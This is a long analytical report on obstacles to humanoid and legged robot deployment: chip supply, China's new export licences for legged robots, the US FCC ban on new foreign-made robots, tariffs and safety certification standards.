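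The halt covers some orders at 16 nanometres and below, a technology about a decade old. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists car chips, the chips most similar to robot computers, among those at risk. A Chinese humanoid maker may therefore be able to buy Nvidia's robot computer without a licence, while a Chinese chip designer needs a licence to have a competing chip made in Taiwan. In the short term, the rule could increase Chinese robot makers' dependence on Nvidia.

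### Is the problem certification or supply?

McKinsey argues that robot computers are hard to integrate and certify, but that the chips themselves are not scarce. Humanoids have no equivalent of the standard, safety-certified control units used in cars. A maker has to connect an AI computer, dozens of joint controllers and its own software, and then show that the whole system responds safely to faults. Outside suppliers struggle to design a standard product because robot makers keep changing their software.

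VerWey supports the part of McKinsey's claim about supply. He wrote in February 2026 that ordinary commercial electronics had more than enough computing power for most current robots. Since then, higher prices and discontinued modules have made the claim look a little too optimistic, but the volumes humanoids need are still small.

The gap in certified computers may also be narrowing. Connect Tech says it will support the IGX T3000, a version of Nvidia's new T3000 module with functional safety certification, which covers how a system detects and handles its own faults. The module could save robot makers some work, but its certificate won't cover the robot's joints, its software or the way it falls. McKinsey is probably right about humanoids that work next to people, but its argument does little to explain why so few humanoids work behind fences, where a certified computer matters less.

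One sign that chips were the main limit on robot production would be finished robots sitting in factories without computers. Other signs would be robot makers paying well above Nvidia's list prices, or companies with their own chips, such as Tesla, expanding while those that rely on Nvidia's Jetson computers could not.

Chip shortages do not seem to have slowed humanoid robots so far. Shipments grew quickly in the first half of 2026, even though memory was already scarce. Prices for Nvidia's Jetson computers rose only in July, so shipments in the second half of the year will be a better test. A conflict or earthquake in Taiwan could cause a shortage much faster than growing demand for robots could. Most of the leading Western humanoid makers would lose their main source of computers at the same time, because they rely on Nvidia, and Asian suppliers account for about 90% of Nvidia's production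 costs, according to Tom's Hardware.

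## Getting an export licence for robots and joints

American export rules limit which chips Chinese robot makers can buy, and from 29 December 2026 those makers will also need China's permission to sell some robots abroad. China's commerce ministry and customs administration issued the new rules on 30 November in Announcement No. 63, which covers many robot dogs, some of their joints, and a wide range of software and know-how for legged robots. Foreign buyers have few other suppliers. Chinese companies shipped over 90% of the world's four-legged robots in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 易玉琴's *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* (2026).

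### How a dual-use licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer for a stated purpose. Governments often require one for dual-use items, meaning products, programs and know-how with both civilian and military uses. A control list describes each item and often sets technical thresholds, so a fast robot may need a licence while a slow one of the same type does not. A Chinese exporter goes through four steps:

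1. The exporter compares the product with the control list. The customs code doesn't settle the question, because Announcement No. 63 gives codes only for reference.
2. The exporter identifies the final user and the intended use, and applies to the commerce ministry. Applications normally go through the ministry's online system, according to *中国両用品目輸出許可申請表作成ガイドラインの公表等について* (2025) by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control advice.
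3. The ministry reviews the application and approves or refuses it.
4. The exporter declares the goods to customs as dual-use items and gives their control code.

The ministry should normally decide within 45 working days of accepting an application, according to 易玉琴's description of a guide from Beijing's city authorities. Time spent on some special reviews doesn't count towards that limit. If the ministry accepts an application on 29 December 2026, the decision should come by early March 2027, allowing for the Spring Festival holiday. The exporter also needs time before applying to classify the product and check the user.

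In September 2025 the ministry proposed treating an export as unlicensed if its item, destination, end user or end use differs from what the licence states, CISTEC reports in *両用品目輸出許可証管理弁法（修訂草案）の意見公開募集に関する通知について* (2025). Under such a rule, a dealer with a licence to supply a German power company would need a new licence to sell the same robot to a mine.

The ministry can also block a sale because of who the buyer is. In January 2026 it banned all dual-use exports to Japanese military users, according to the law-firm article *我国出口管制下的企业合规研究* (2026). In June it put ten American organisations, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, on its export control list (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). It added twenty Japanese organisations days later (MOFCOM, 2026). These restrictions apply to dual-use items in general, so from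 29 December they will also apply to the newly listed robots.

A government can also tighten its export rules later for a single destination. China tightened controls on exports of drone-related dual-use items to the United States in August 2026, according to a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce development centre (2026).

### Which robots need a licence

Announcement No. 63 has separate thresholds for robots that walk on feet and robots with wheels at the ends of their legs.

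| Property | Robot with feet | Robot with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight with battery, at rated load | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Total weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Stable operation in heat or cold | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
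| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of these conditions. A light robot dog that can climb onto a 30-centimetre ledge therefore needs one, even if it is slow and has a short range.

Two of the conditions are unclear. "At rated load" could mean that the robot's cargo counts towards its weight, in which case a 50-kilogram robot rated to carry 30 kilograms would reach the limit. The communication condition probably doesn't include ordinary Wi-Fi, because if it did, almost every robot dog would need a licence and the other thresholds would be pointless.

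### Does the rule cover humanoids?

News reports differ on whether China's export rules cover humanoids. *Kina stoppar export av stora humanoida robotar* ("China stops export of large humanoid robots"; Stenlund, 2026) describes the rules as restrictions on large, powerful humanoids. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that the hardware rule excludes robots with one or two legs.

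The ministry's text supports Stan. A note below the thresholds excludes one- and two-legged robots of any weight unless they can join together to form a controlled robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) points out that small humanoids are well under the weight limit, but a 100-kilogram two-legged humanoid doesn't need a licence either. The word "stop" is also wrong, because even the robots on the list can be exported with a licence.

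Joints made for humanoids also appear to be outside the rule. An integrated joint needs a licence only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- The maker specially designed it for a robot on the control list.
- Its maximum torque, or turning force, is above 200 newton-metres.
- Its maximum torque is above 100 newton-metres per kilogram of joint.

A joint designed only for humanoids does not meet the first condition, however strong it is. Western humanoid makers can therefore probably keep buying Chinese joints, although the ministry has some room to intervene. According to CISTEC, the ministry's 2025 application guide treats products containing controlled minerals as dual-use items in circumstances such as a danger to national security. This could apply to joints whose magnets contain dysprosium.

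The software and know-how rules apply to items specially designed for any type of legged robot, which the announcement defines as one that moves on one or more legs. This definition covers humanoids that walk but not those on a wheeled base.

Four kinds of software need a licence: robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to remote computers, and systems for collecting data and training AI models. The ten kinds of know-how include the design of arms and dexterous hands, sensing, navigation, decision-making and the coordination of several robots. None of these entries has a performance threshold. The only exemption is for movement-control know-how used in basic research.

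The phrase "specially designed" again limits what needs a licence. A simulator built for two-legged robots needs one, but a general physics simulator that engineers also use for cars probably doesn't. An AI model that can control arms, wheeled robots and humanoids is harder to classify.

The announcement leaves unclear whether a humanoid's preinstalled operating system needs its own licence when the robot is exported. If the ministry decides that it does, the exemption for humanoid hardware will be of little use. The Chinese humanoid maker UBTech said on 1 December that it understood the rules to have no direct impact on its business or products. But 易玉琴 advises companies to assess the robot and its software separately, and notes that Unitree, AgiBot and others are expanding abroad through software licensing, developer platforms and joint research. The rules may affect those activities more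 than sales of the robots themselves.

### Three examples

These examples use specifications that Unitree publishes for its own products.

| Product | Relevant specifications | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| R1, a small humanoid | Two legs, under 30 kg | No, for the robot itself |
| B2, an industrial robot dog | Four legs, about 60 kg, over 6 metres per second | Very probably |
| Leg joint of the H1, a full-size humanoid | 360 newton-metres, 189 newton-metres per kilogram | No, if Unitree designed it only for humanoids |

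The B2 is below both weight limits unless its cargo counts, but its speed of 6 metres per second (21.6 kilometres an hour) is above the limit for robots with feet. The business newspaper Yicai also considers the B2 likely to need a licence, although that depends on its configuration, its rated load and the authorities' decision (吕倩, 2026, *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱*).

The H1's joint is well above both torque limits and is exempt only because Unitree designed it for a humanoid. The same joint would need a licence if Unitree had designed it for the B2, a robot dog. A joint used in both kinds of robot could lead to a dispute, because the announcement doesn't explain how to decide which one it was specially designed for.

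### Shipments near the thresholds

A robot just below the limits can still be held at customs. If its specifications are close to a threshold, the exporter must state on the customs form that it is not a controlled item and list the exact figures. If customs officers doubt that this information is complete, accurate or true, they will question it and hold the goods in the meantime.

The announcement doesn't define "close" or limit how long customs can hold a shipment. A top speed of 19 kilometres an hour doesn't by itself mean a robot dog needs a licence, but its maker should have test results ready to prove that speed. Without them, a robot that needs no licence could conceivably arrive later than one that already has a licence.

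### How much delay could licences cause?

In June 2025 the Chinese company Deep Robotics flew four robot dogs, each weighing over 50 kilograms, from Ningbo to Germany, according to China Daily's *China's quadruped robots take off for global markets via Ningbo airport* (2025). If a similar order needs a licence in 2027, the delay will depend largely on when the company can apply. If it is building the robots for a known customer, it can apply while it builds them, and the nine-week review may not delay delivery. Companies that send stock to foreign dealers often can't name the final user in advance, so the review may begin only after a dealer finds a buyer.

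If every controlled robot started work nine weeks late, about 13% fewer would be in use abroad at any given time. This assumes that use abroad grows as fast as production of four-legged robots has, about 2.3-fold a year. Refusals or much longer reviews would have a larger effect.

Waiting for an export licence adds little interest cost. Deep Robotics' X-series robots sold for an average of 287,500 yuan (about $42,500) in 2025. Financing one for nine weeks at 5% a year would cost about 2,500 yuan, less than 1% of the price. Losing a customer because the delivery date is uncertain would cost far more.

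Repairs could be a bigger problem than new orders. A replacement leg joint for a controlled robot may need its own licence, and the robot could stand idle for two months while the customer waits for the part. Buyers can reduce this risk by ordering spare joints with the robot, preferably under the same licence application.

Makers could sell slower export versions, but a robot has to stay below every threshold to avoid the licence, so reducing its speed won't help if it can still climb 30 centimetres. Moving production abroad wouldn't avoid the rules either, since the maker would probably have to export controlled know-how to the new factory. Buyers can buy from Boston Dynamics in the United States or ANYbotics in Switzerland, but those companies would need time to replace much of China's output.

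### Beijing's reasons and the market's reaction

A commerce ministry spokesperson said that the listed items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that China would approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The hardware thresholds fit the stated military uses, because an army would want a scouting robot to travel far, cross obstacles and work in extreme cold.

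The software and know-how rules are harder to explain on military grounds alone, because they have no performance thresholds and cover dexterous hands and communication with people. They fit better with an effort to keep robotics expertise in China. *China Imposes Export Controls on Legged Robots and Robot AI Software* (Faisal, 2026) interprets the rules this way. It also reports that in November, in related moves, the ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies and regulators blocked the Chinese part of the purchase of ABB's robotics division by SoftBank, a Japanese investor. Beijing may also want something to bargain with after the American import restrictions of July, but there is no direct evidence of that.

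Unitree's shares fell 8.04% on 1 December. The company earned 732 million yuan abroad in 2025, or 43.65% of its main business revenue, but much less revenue than that is at risk. Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial robot dogs, the products most likely to need licences, will bring in about 10% of Unitree's revenue in 2026, including sales within China. If Unitree sells the same share of these robots abroad as it does of its products overall, their exports would bring in only about 4% of its revenue. Investors may have overreacted, or they may expect the software rules to affect humanoids as well.

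Other companies depend more on industrial customers. 智元酷拓, another Chinese robot-dog maker, shipped nearly 70% of its robots to industrial customers in the first half of 2026, and 40% of its deliveries went abroad. Deep Robotics' foreign revenue grew about 500% in 2025, and over half of its total revenue comes from its X-series robots.

The rules' effect on deliveries can't be measured until they start, and even the first months of data will be difficult to interpret. Exporters may rush to ship robots in December, which would make January's exports look weak even if the ministry issues licences quickly. Export figures for legged robots will also include models that need no licence, because they share a customs code. The time from application to decision and the number of refusals would be better measures, if companies disclose them. China's rare-earth exports fell sharply in the first two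 months of licensing and then recovered, which is another reason to be cautious about early data.

### Export controls in other countries

The United States and Japan both belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on a common list of dual-use items. China is not a member. The list includes robots specially designed for places with explosive munitions, robots hardened against strong radiation, and robots made to work above 30,000 metres. An ordinary warehouse humanoid or inspection robot dog meets none of these descriptions.

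An American company can therefore usually ship a civilian humanoid to Germany or Japan without a licence for the robot itself. Sales to embargoed countries, military users or blacklisted companies can still require a licence, and robots designed as weapons fall under separate arms-export rules. China's new thresholds cover many more commercial robots than the Wassenaar list.

Export controls on factory equipment may affect the number of humanoids more than controls on robots and joints. Wassenaar members also restrict some high-precision machine tools, and new Japanese export rules for machine tools took effect in August 2026, according to a later issue of the Shenzhen bulletin. Chinese production of precision reducers and roller screws relies on foreign machine tools, so tighter controls could slow it, but reducer output was still growing fast through September.

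## Getting permission to import and sell in the United States

An export licence doesn't guarantee entry to the buyer's country. Since 28 July 2026 the United States has used a rule about radio equipment to refuse entry to new models of most foreign-made mobile robots, including those from allies such as Germany and Japan.

Nearly every electronic product gives off radio waves, either on purpose, to connect to Wi-Fi, for example, or as a by-product of its circuits. These waves can interfere with other products, so most electronic products need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can import, advertise or sell them. A humanoid contains a Wi-Fi radio, at least one fast computer and dozens of motor controllers, so it needs authorisation, as a laptop does.

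A 2019 law added a security check to this technical one. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that national-security agencies judge an unacceptable risk, and it can't authorise anything on the list. It also can't add products on its own initiative, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). The first entries, from March 2021, named five Chinese companies, including Huawei.

In December 2025 the agencies began listing whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones. They then added home routers, followed in July 2026 by power inverters and "advanced robotic devices". The newer entries apply to products from every foreign country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes them as clearly aimed at China.

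### Which robots the rule covers

Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. The rule covers a foreign-made robot that meets all of these conditions:

- It can move along the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, following commands or sensor data.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
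- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings.
- It has a wired or wireless network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, which is far slower than ordinary Wi-Fi.
- Software controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation.

| Machine | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid or robot dog | Yes | The definition names both |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Usually | Most weigh over 2 kilograms with their dock |
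| Automated guided vehicle | Often | Following a fixed route doesn't exempt it |
| Factory arm bolted to the floor | No | Fixed robots are exempt |
| Driverless car | No | Connected vehicles are exempt |
| Drone | No | Drones have their own entry on the list |
| Surgical robot or powered wheelchair | No | Medical devices are exempt |

The FCC did not clarify how the rule applies to guided vehicles until 20 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Some other machines remain hard to classify. A humanoid torso bolted to a workbench is probably exempt as a fixed robot, but mounting it on a wheeled base would probably bring it under the rule. A buyer who doesn't need a robot to move from place to place could therefore avoid the rule by choosing a fixed one.

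### Models that the FCC has already authorised

Makers can keep producing, importing and selling any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners can keep using it. But the FCC could withdraw those authorisations, as it has done or proposed to do for Huawei equipment and some drones.

Makers of covered robots can't change the hardware of an authorised model without a waiver. Software updates would have faced the same ban, but the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows them until at least 1 January 2029 if they "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". Permitted updates include security patches and those that keep a robot working. Humanoids improve largely through new AI models, but the waiver doesn't mention updates that add abilities. A maker that wants to teach its authorised humanoid to fold laundry may therefore need to ask whether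 the waiver applies.

The freeze on hardware could also cause trouble within a few years. A foreign maker whose authorised robot contains a computer that Nvidia is discontinuing would probably need a waiver to switch to a newer computer.

The hardware rule affected the automated guided vehicles in Intel's chip factories. *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reported on 20 October that Intel was worried the vehicles would not receive equipment updates and its American chip production would suffer. The FCC granted a one-year waiver on 22 October to prevent disruption for Intel's customers, according to *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (Collins, 2026).

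The FCC's one-year waiver lets Intel use and maintain particular automated guided vehicles at its American plants, and modify them in specified ways, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026). Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) calls it the first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorised robot. The FCC has routinely granted similar waivers for routers. AT&T, for example, applied for one in May, according to the FCC (2026).

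Other companies may find it harder than Intel did to get a waiver. Intel makes a product that the government wants made in the United States, and it told the FCC that no domestic vehicle could replace the ones it had. A warehouse that prefers a foreign robot only because it is cheaper can't make the same case. Intel may have to apply again in October 2027.

Laboratories may be able to import unauthorised robots under exceptions for research and development. The FCC has proposed cutting the limit on such imports from 4,000 units to 40. Forty would be enough for most university laboratories, but perhaps not for a company that uses hundreds of robots to collect training data.

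### When an American-made robot counts as foreign

The rule can also block robots that American companies assemble in the United States. It treats a robot as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product" under the Buy American standard, which the government wrote for its own purchases. To qualify, a company must manufacture the robot in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* confirms that the test applies to American companies.

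Suppose joints make up 55% of a humanoid's parts cost, sensors 15%, computers 14%, and the frame and battery 8% each. These shares are invented, but they fall within McKinsey's ranges. The table shows how the robot would fare if a company assembled it in the United States.

| Components made in the United States | American share | Until the end of 2028 | From 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame and battery | 16% | Foreign | Foreign |
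| Everything except the joints | 45% | Foreign | Foreign |
| Joints, frame and battery | 71% | Domestic | Foreign |
| Joints, sensors, frame and battery | 86% | Domestic | Domestic |

Imported joints are enough to make this robot foreign under the Buy American test, even if everything else is American. Replacing Chinese joints with Japanese or German ones doesn't help, because only American components count. A maker that builds its own joints in the United States is in a better position, because the test generally depends on where the parts that go directly into the finished product are made. A joint built in Texas with Japanese gears and Chinese magnets may therefore count as American.

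Robot parts remain legal to import because the Covered List entry for robots includes only complete robots, unlike the entry for drones, which also includes their critical components. An American company can therefore keep buying Chinese motors, but a new model that uses them may fail the content test. Since 13 October, a separate rule has barred some products that contain chips from companies named on the list, such as Huawei.

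### Conditional approval by the Department of War

A maker whose new robot counts as foreign can still ask for conditional approval, which exempts a particular model or class of robots from the Covered List. Only the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, can grant this approval for robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

The applicant must disclose its corporate structure, foreign ownership and supply chain, and submit a plan to start or expand production of the robot in the United States. If the Department of War finds that the robot poses no unacceptable risk, it informs the FCC, which updates the list. The maker can then apply for ordinary radio authorisation.

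By 20 November 2026, 71 companies had exemptions covering drones, routers, robots and inverters, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Together they promised to invest $4.4 billion and create 4,700 jobs, an average of about $62 million and 66 jobs each. RYT9 doesn't report how many of the 71 make robots. A few large companies may account for most of the money, but a young robot maker might struggle to promise even a tenth of the average.

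### What happened with drones

The drone entry is seven months older than the robot entry, so it better shows how fast approvals come and who gets them. The government began loosening the drone rule within weeks.

| Date | Change to the drone rule |
|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical components join the list |
| 7 January 2026 | Drones vetted for military use, and those that pass the Buy American test, become exempt for a year |
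| 18 March 2026 | First four conditional approvals |
| 10 June 2026 | Eleven manufacturers exempt, none of them Chinese |
| 15 June 2026 | Toy drones come off the list |
| 21 July 2026 | The FCC announces an extension of approvals and exemptions |

The January drone exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *FCC Issues Exemptions Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign Made Drones*. The FCC's (2026) Covered List, published on 28 July, gives 1 January 2028 instead. The Buy American exemption for robots is part of the definition of a foreign-produced robot and has no end date, so robot makers don't need it to be extended.

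The first four drone approvals came 12 weeks after the listing. They covered individual models, such as ScoutDI's Scout 137, and lasted only until the end of 2026, according to AVweb's *FCC Exempts Four Drones From Import Ban*. If robot approvals took as long, the first would have arrived in late October 2026. For a robot whose sales double every year, a three-month wait would reduce the number in use by about 16%, and a six-month wait by 29%.

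Short approvals are awkward for companies that must also promise to build factories. DroneXL's *FCC Clears VEX AIR Classroom Drone From Covered List* (2026) reports that a small drone for indoor classroom use received clearance for less than seven months, while a router received clearance into December 2027. A seven-month approval would expire long before most new Western factories could be finished. The July extension shows that the government is willing to renew approvals, but a company can't count on renewal when deciding whether to invest.

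The drone record is discouraging for Chinese robot makers. By June no Chinese manufacturer had received conditional approval, and DJI and Autel, the two that DroneXL discusses, were contesting their place on the list. A European or Japanese robot maker should probably plan for a delay of three to six months, while a Chinese one should plan to sell only its older models.

### How many robots the rule could cost

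IDC modelled the American market under what it calls its worst case, in which the rule stays in place until 2030. The table shows how far each category would fall below IDC's earlier forecast.

| Category | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Household cleaning robots | 4% | 18% |
| Professional and commercial robots | 29% | 43% |
| Humanoids | 41% | 58% |

Cleaning robots are least affected because their makers already have many authorised models, and Americans are less eager than Europeans or Chinese to buy the newest features. Humanoids become outdated faster. IDC expects American humanoid makers to reach mass production only at the end of 2028, so they couldn't replace the missing foreign robots before then.

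IDC has not been consistent about what the 58% measures. On its August page, it appears to apply the figure to the number of robots, and says that humanoids would lose nearly four-fifths of their 2030 revenue. But Ganglani quotes IDC analysts in October as saying that revenue would be 58% lower. If the number of robots fell 58% and revenue fell 80%, the average price would have to be about half IDC's forecast. That could happen if buyers were left with old, cheap models, though it would be an odd result of a rule that favours expensive American ones. The safest conclusion is that revenue would fall by at least 58%.

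Ganglani also gives IDC's estimate of more than $6 billion in lost revenue and the slowdown in annual growth from 13% to 9% without making clear that both figures cover all three categories from 2026 to 2030. Humanoids account for only part of either figure.

IDC expects worldwide humanoid shipments to exceed 750,000 in 2030, which would require them to nearly double each year from the pace of early 2026. If American sales would otherwise grow that fast, a 41% gap in 2027 would amount to a delay of about nine months, and a 58% gap in 2030 to a delay of about 15 months.

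IDC assumes that foreign makers will keep their authorised models attractive by changing the hardware configuration as well as the software, but Wiley reads the rule as requiring a waiver for hardware changes. If the FCC refused such waivers, or withdrew old authorisations, the loss could be larger than in the worst case. However, the drone rule became looser several times in its first seven months, and a similar loosening for robots would reduce the loss.

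The rule will affect few robots in the near term, because few customers outside China buy humanoids yet. It will matter more if the robots improve quickly before American makers can produce them in volume.

### The security case and its critics

The agencies give two reasons for the rule. First, a robot with cameras, microphones and a network connection could collect data for a foreign intelligence service, or an attacker could "remotely commandeer" it. A hijacked humanoid could do more physical damage than a hijacked camera. Second, a country that relies on foreign robots could lose its supply in a crisis, which is a reasonable worry given China's licences for magnets and robot dogs.

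The rule fits the second concern better than the first. Authorised Chinese robots remain on sale, and their makers can keep sending them software updates until at least 2029. An attacker might use those updates to take control of the robots. The FCC had a good reason for the waiver, because banning updates would leave known flaws unpatched, but the risk remains. The content test also measures cybersecurity poorly, since it counts a Japanese robot with excellent security as foreign and can pass an American one with weak security. The Department of War's individual reviews should catch some of these differences, but only among makers that apply.

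Supporters see the rule as a way to build an American industry. IDC's *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026) reports cautious support overall among the eight specialists in Koetsier's *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (2026). One panellist, from a component supplier, expected the rule to encourage domestic production. Another called it a sensible first step because American companies could still buy the best foreign motors and sensors while domestic suppliers grew.

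IDC disagrees about the parts. Its research suggests companies will bring final assembly to the United States but keep importing components for the foreseeable future. It also warns of worker shortages and hidden costs. If IDC is right, many American-assembled humanoids will fail the content test, and their makers will need the same conditional approval as foreign rivals. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) dates the determinations behind the rule to 27 July, the day before the rule took effect, so makers had no time to change suppliers first.

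The effect on American makers will therefore depend on where they get their joints. A company that already builds them in the United States could benefit from losing cheap Chinese competitors, while a start-up that buys complete joints from China could be unable to sell its next model. Some start-ups already have trouble getting parts. Ganglani cites a report by The Information that American robotics companies have smuggled parts from China in their luggage.

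### Tariffs on robots and parts

The government could also make imported robots more expensive. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, after an investigation by the Commerce Department. The department began investigating robots and industrial machinery in September 2025. President Trump followed that investigation with a proclamation on 28 October 2026, which orders trade talks and requires a report by 26 April 2027 but sets no tariff.

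The proclamation doesn't raise the price of a robot today, but a company planning a large order for mid-2027 can't be sure what it will pay. A 25% tariff, for example, would add $7,500 to a humanoid with an import value of $30,000, or about 38 cents an hour over 20,000 working hours. The Covered List is a much bigger obstacle for anyone who wants a new model, because paying more doesn't get an unauthorised robot into the country.

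Earlier tariffs also affect robot parts from China. The US government imposed duties of up to 25% on many Chinese motors, gears and bearings in 2018 and 2019. In 2024 it decided to impose a 25% duty on Chinese permanent magnets and on lithium-ion batteries for products other than electric cars, starting in January 2026. An American company that imports these parts pays the duties even if it builds its robots in the United States.

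A 25% tariff on Chinese joints would add roughly $4,600 to $6,900 to the cost of building a robot like Tesla's Optimus. Its maker would still have little reason to switch suppliers, because joints from elsewhere would cost $34,000 to $51,000 more than Chinese ones before the tariff. The tariff would have to reach about 185% before the Chinese joints lost their price advantage.

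## Getting a robot certified as safe

A robot that can be legally imported may still be unsafe to work near. If a safety system cuts the power, an industrial arm stops where it is, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto a worker.

At one stage, the safety controller for Agility Robotics' robot Digit was outside the robot, and Digit would fall if the two lost contact, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. This kind of stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling over, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains, whereas a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately.

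The safety functions of Digit's new controller meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The ISO 13849 standard defines that level as less than one dangerous failure per million hours. But the rating doesn't cover the robot's balance, so Digit may still fall if a leg motor fails while it is stopping.

### Fences, distance and force limits

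According to Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, distinguished two ways for people and robots to work without a fence between them. Under "cooperative" safety, they share a space but don't touch the same object, while "collaborative" safety allows them to touch the same object.

| Arrangement | Where people can be | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced | Outside the fence while the robot moves | The fence contains a fall, and opening the gate stops the robot |
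| Cooperative | In the same space, at a distance | The robot detects people and reaches a stable position in time |
| Collaborative | Close enough to handle the same object | Any contact stays within force limits, even after a fault |

Fences work well but take up space. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet. Fenced robots also can't work in aisles that people use.

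A robot working without a fence has to stop before a person reaches it. Safety calculations commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. Suppose a humanoid needs half a second to detect someone and another second and a half to stop by kneeling. The person covers 3.2 metres in that time, and the robot needs further clearance for its own movement and a possible fall. If a wheeled robot can detect the person and stop within one second, the person covers at most 1.6 metres.

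Force limits are less useful for a heavy walking robot. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, added the limits from an older document, ISO/TS 15066, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on legal risks. One of them is that a robot should press on a person's chest with no more than about 140 newtons, the weight of 14 kilograms. Digit's fourth version weighs about 65 kilograms, so if it came to rest on someone's chest, it could press with more than four times that force.

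In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, the first version of its Digit robot designed to work without a fence. It uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

If a robot stops for 20 seconds each time someone passes, and 30 people pass every hour, it loses ten minutes of each hour. A humanoid can therefore be safe enough to work without a fence but lose too much time to be worth using in a busy aisle.

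### The procedure, step by step

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a machine meets legal safety requirements. For a humanoid that moves boxes, the whole process would run roughly like this:

1. The maker defines the job, the site and the people nearby, then lists the hazards, such as falls, crushed fingers, dropped boxes and battery fires. For each hazard it estimates how serious an injury could be and how likely. ISO 12100 sets out the method.
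2. It chooses the standards that address those hazards.
3. It removes hazards through design where it can, adds safeguards for the rest, and warns users about what remains. Engineers then test the robot by, for example, pushing it, covering its sensors and cutting its communications.
4. It compiles a technical file containing the risk assessment, drawings, test results and instructions.
5. An outside body examines the robot or the file, if the law or a customer requires this.
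6. The integrator or employer assesses the installed robot, because a machine that is safe on an open floor may be dangerous beside a loading dock.

Every new building needs its own site assessment, so once a maker has thousands of customers, these assessments could take more of the assessors' time than the original certification did.

There is little public evidence on fees because certifiers usually quote for each project. A fixed fee would hurt small makers most. If certification cost $500,000 (an invented figure), it would add $5,000 per robot for a company that sells 100 robots and $50 per robot for one that sells 10,000.

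Assessor capacity is also hard to judge. humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter* names six certifying bodies: TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, exida, SGS and CertX. These firms have long experience with machinery, but none could have much experience certifying humanoids to work without fences.

### No finished standard fits a walking factory robot

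A standard sets out what counts as safe enough, so a robot's maker doesn't have to work that out for itself. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for a new standard. The proposal explains why the existing ones don't fit a robot that has to balance.

| Standard | What it covers | Why it doesn't settle the matter for a factory humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their integration | Does not cover the risks of moving around |
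| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Does not cover industrial sites |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance | Not yet published |

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction only a human operator controls, or the special hazards of freezers, such as those in frozen-food warehouses. Part 2, on integrating these robots into a customer's site, is to follow.

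The comment period on a working draft of ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* closed in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS). A year later the text had reached the next stage, a committee draft, and ISO had begun consulting its members on it. The standard was still in preparation in December 2026. Before it can be published, at least 75% of the member bodies that vote must approve it as a draft international standard, and it must then pass a confirmation vote (ISO, 2026).

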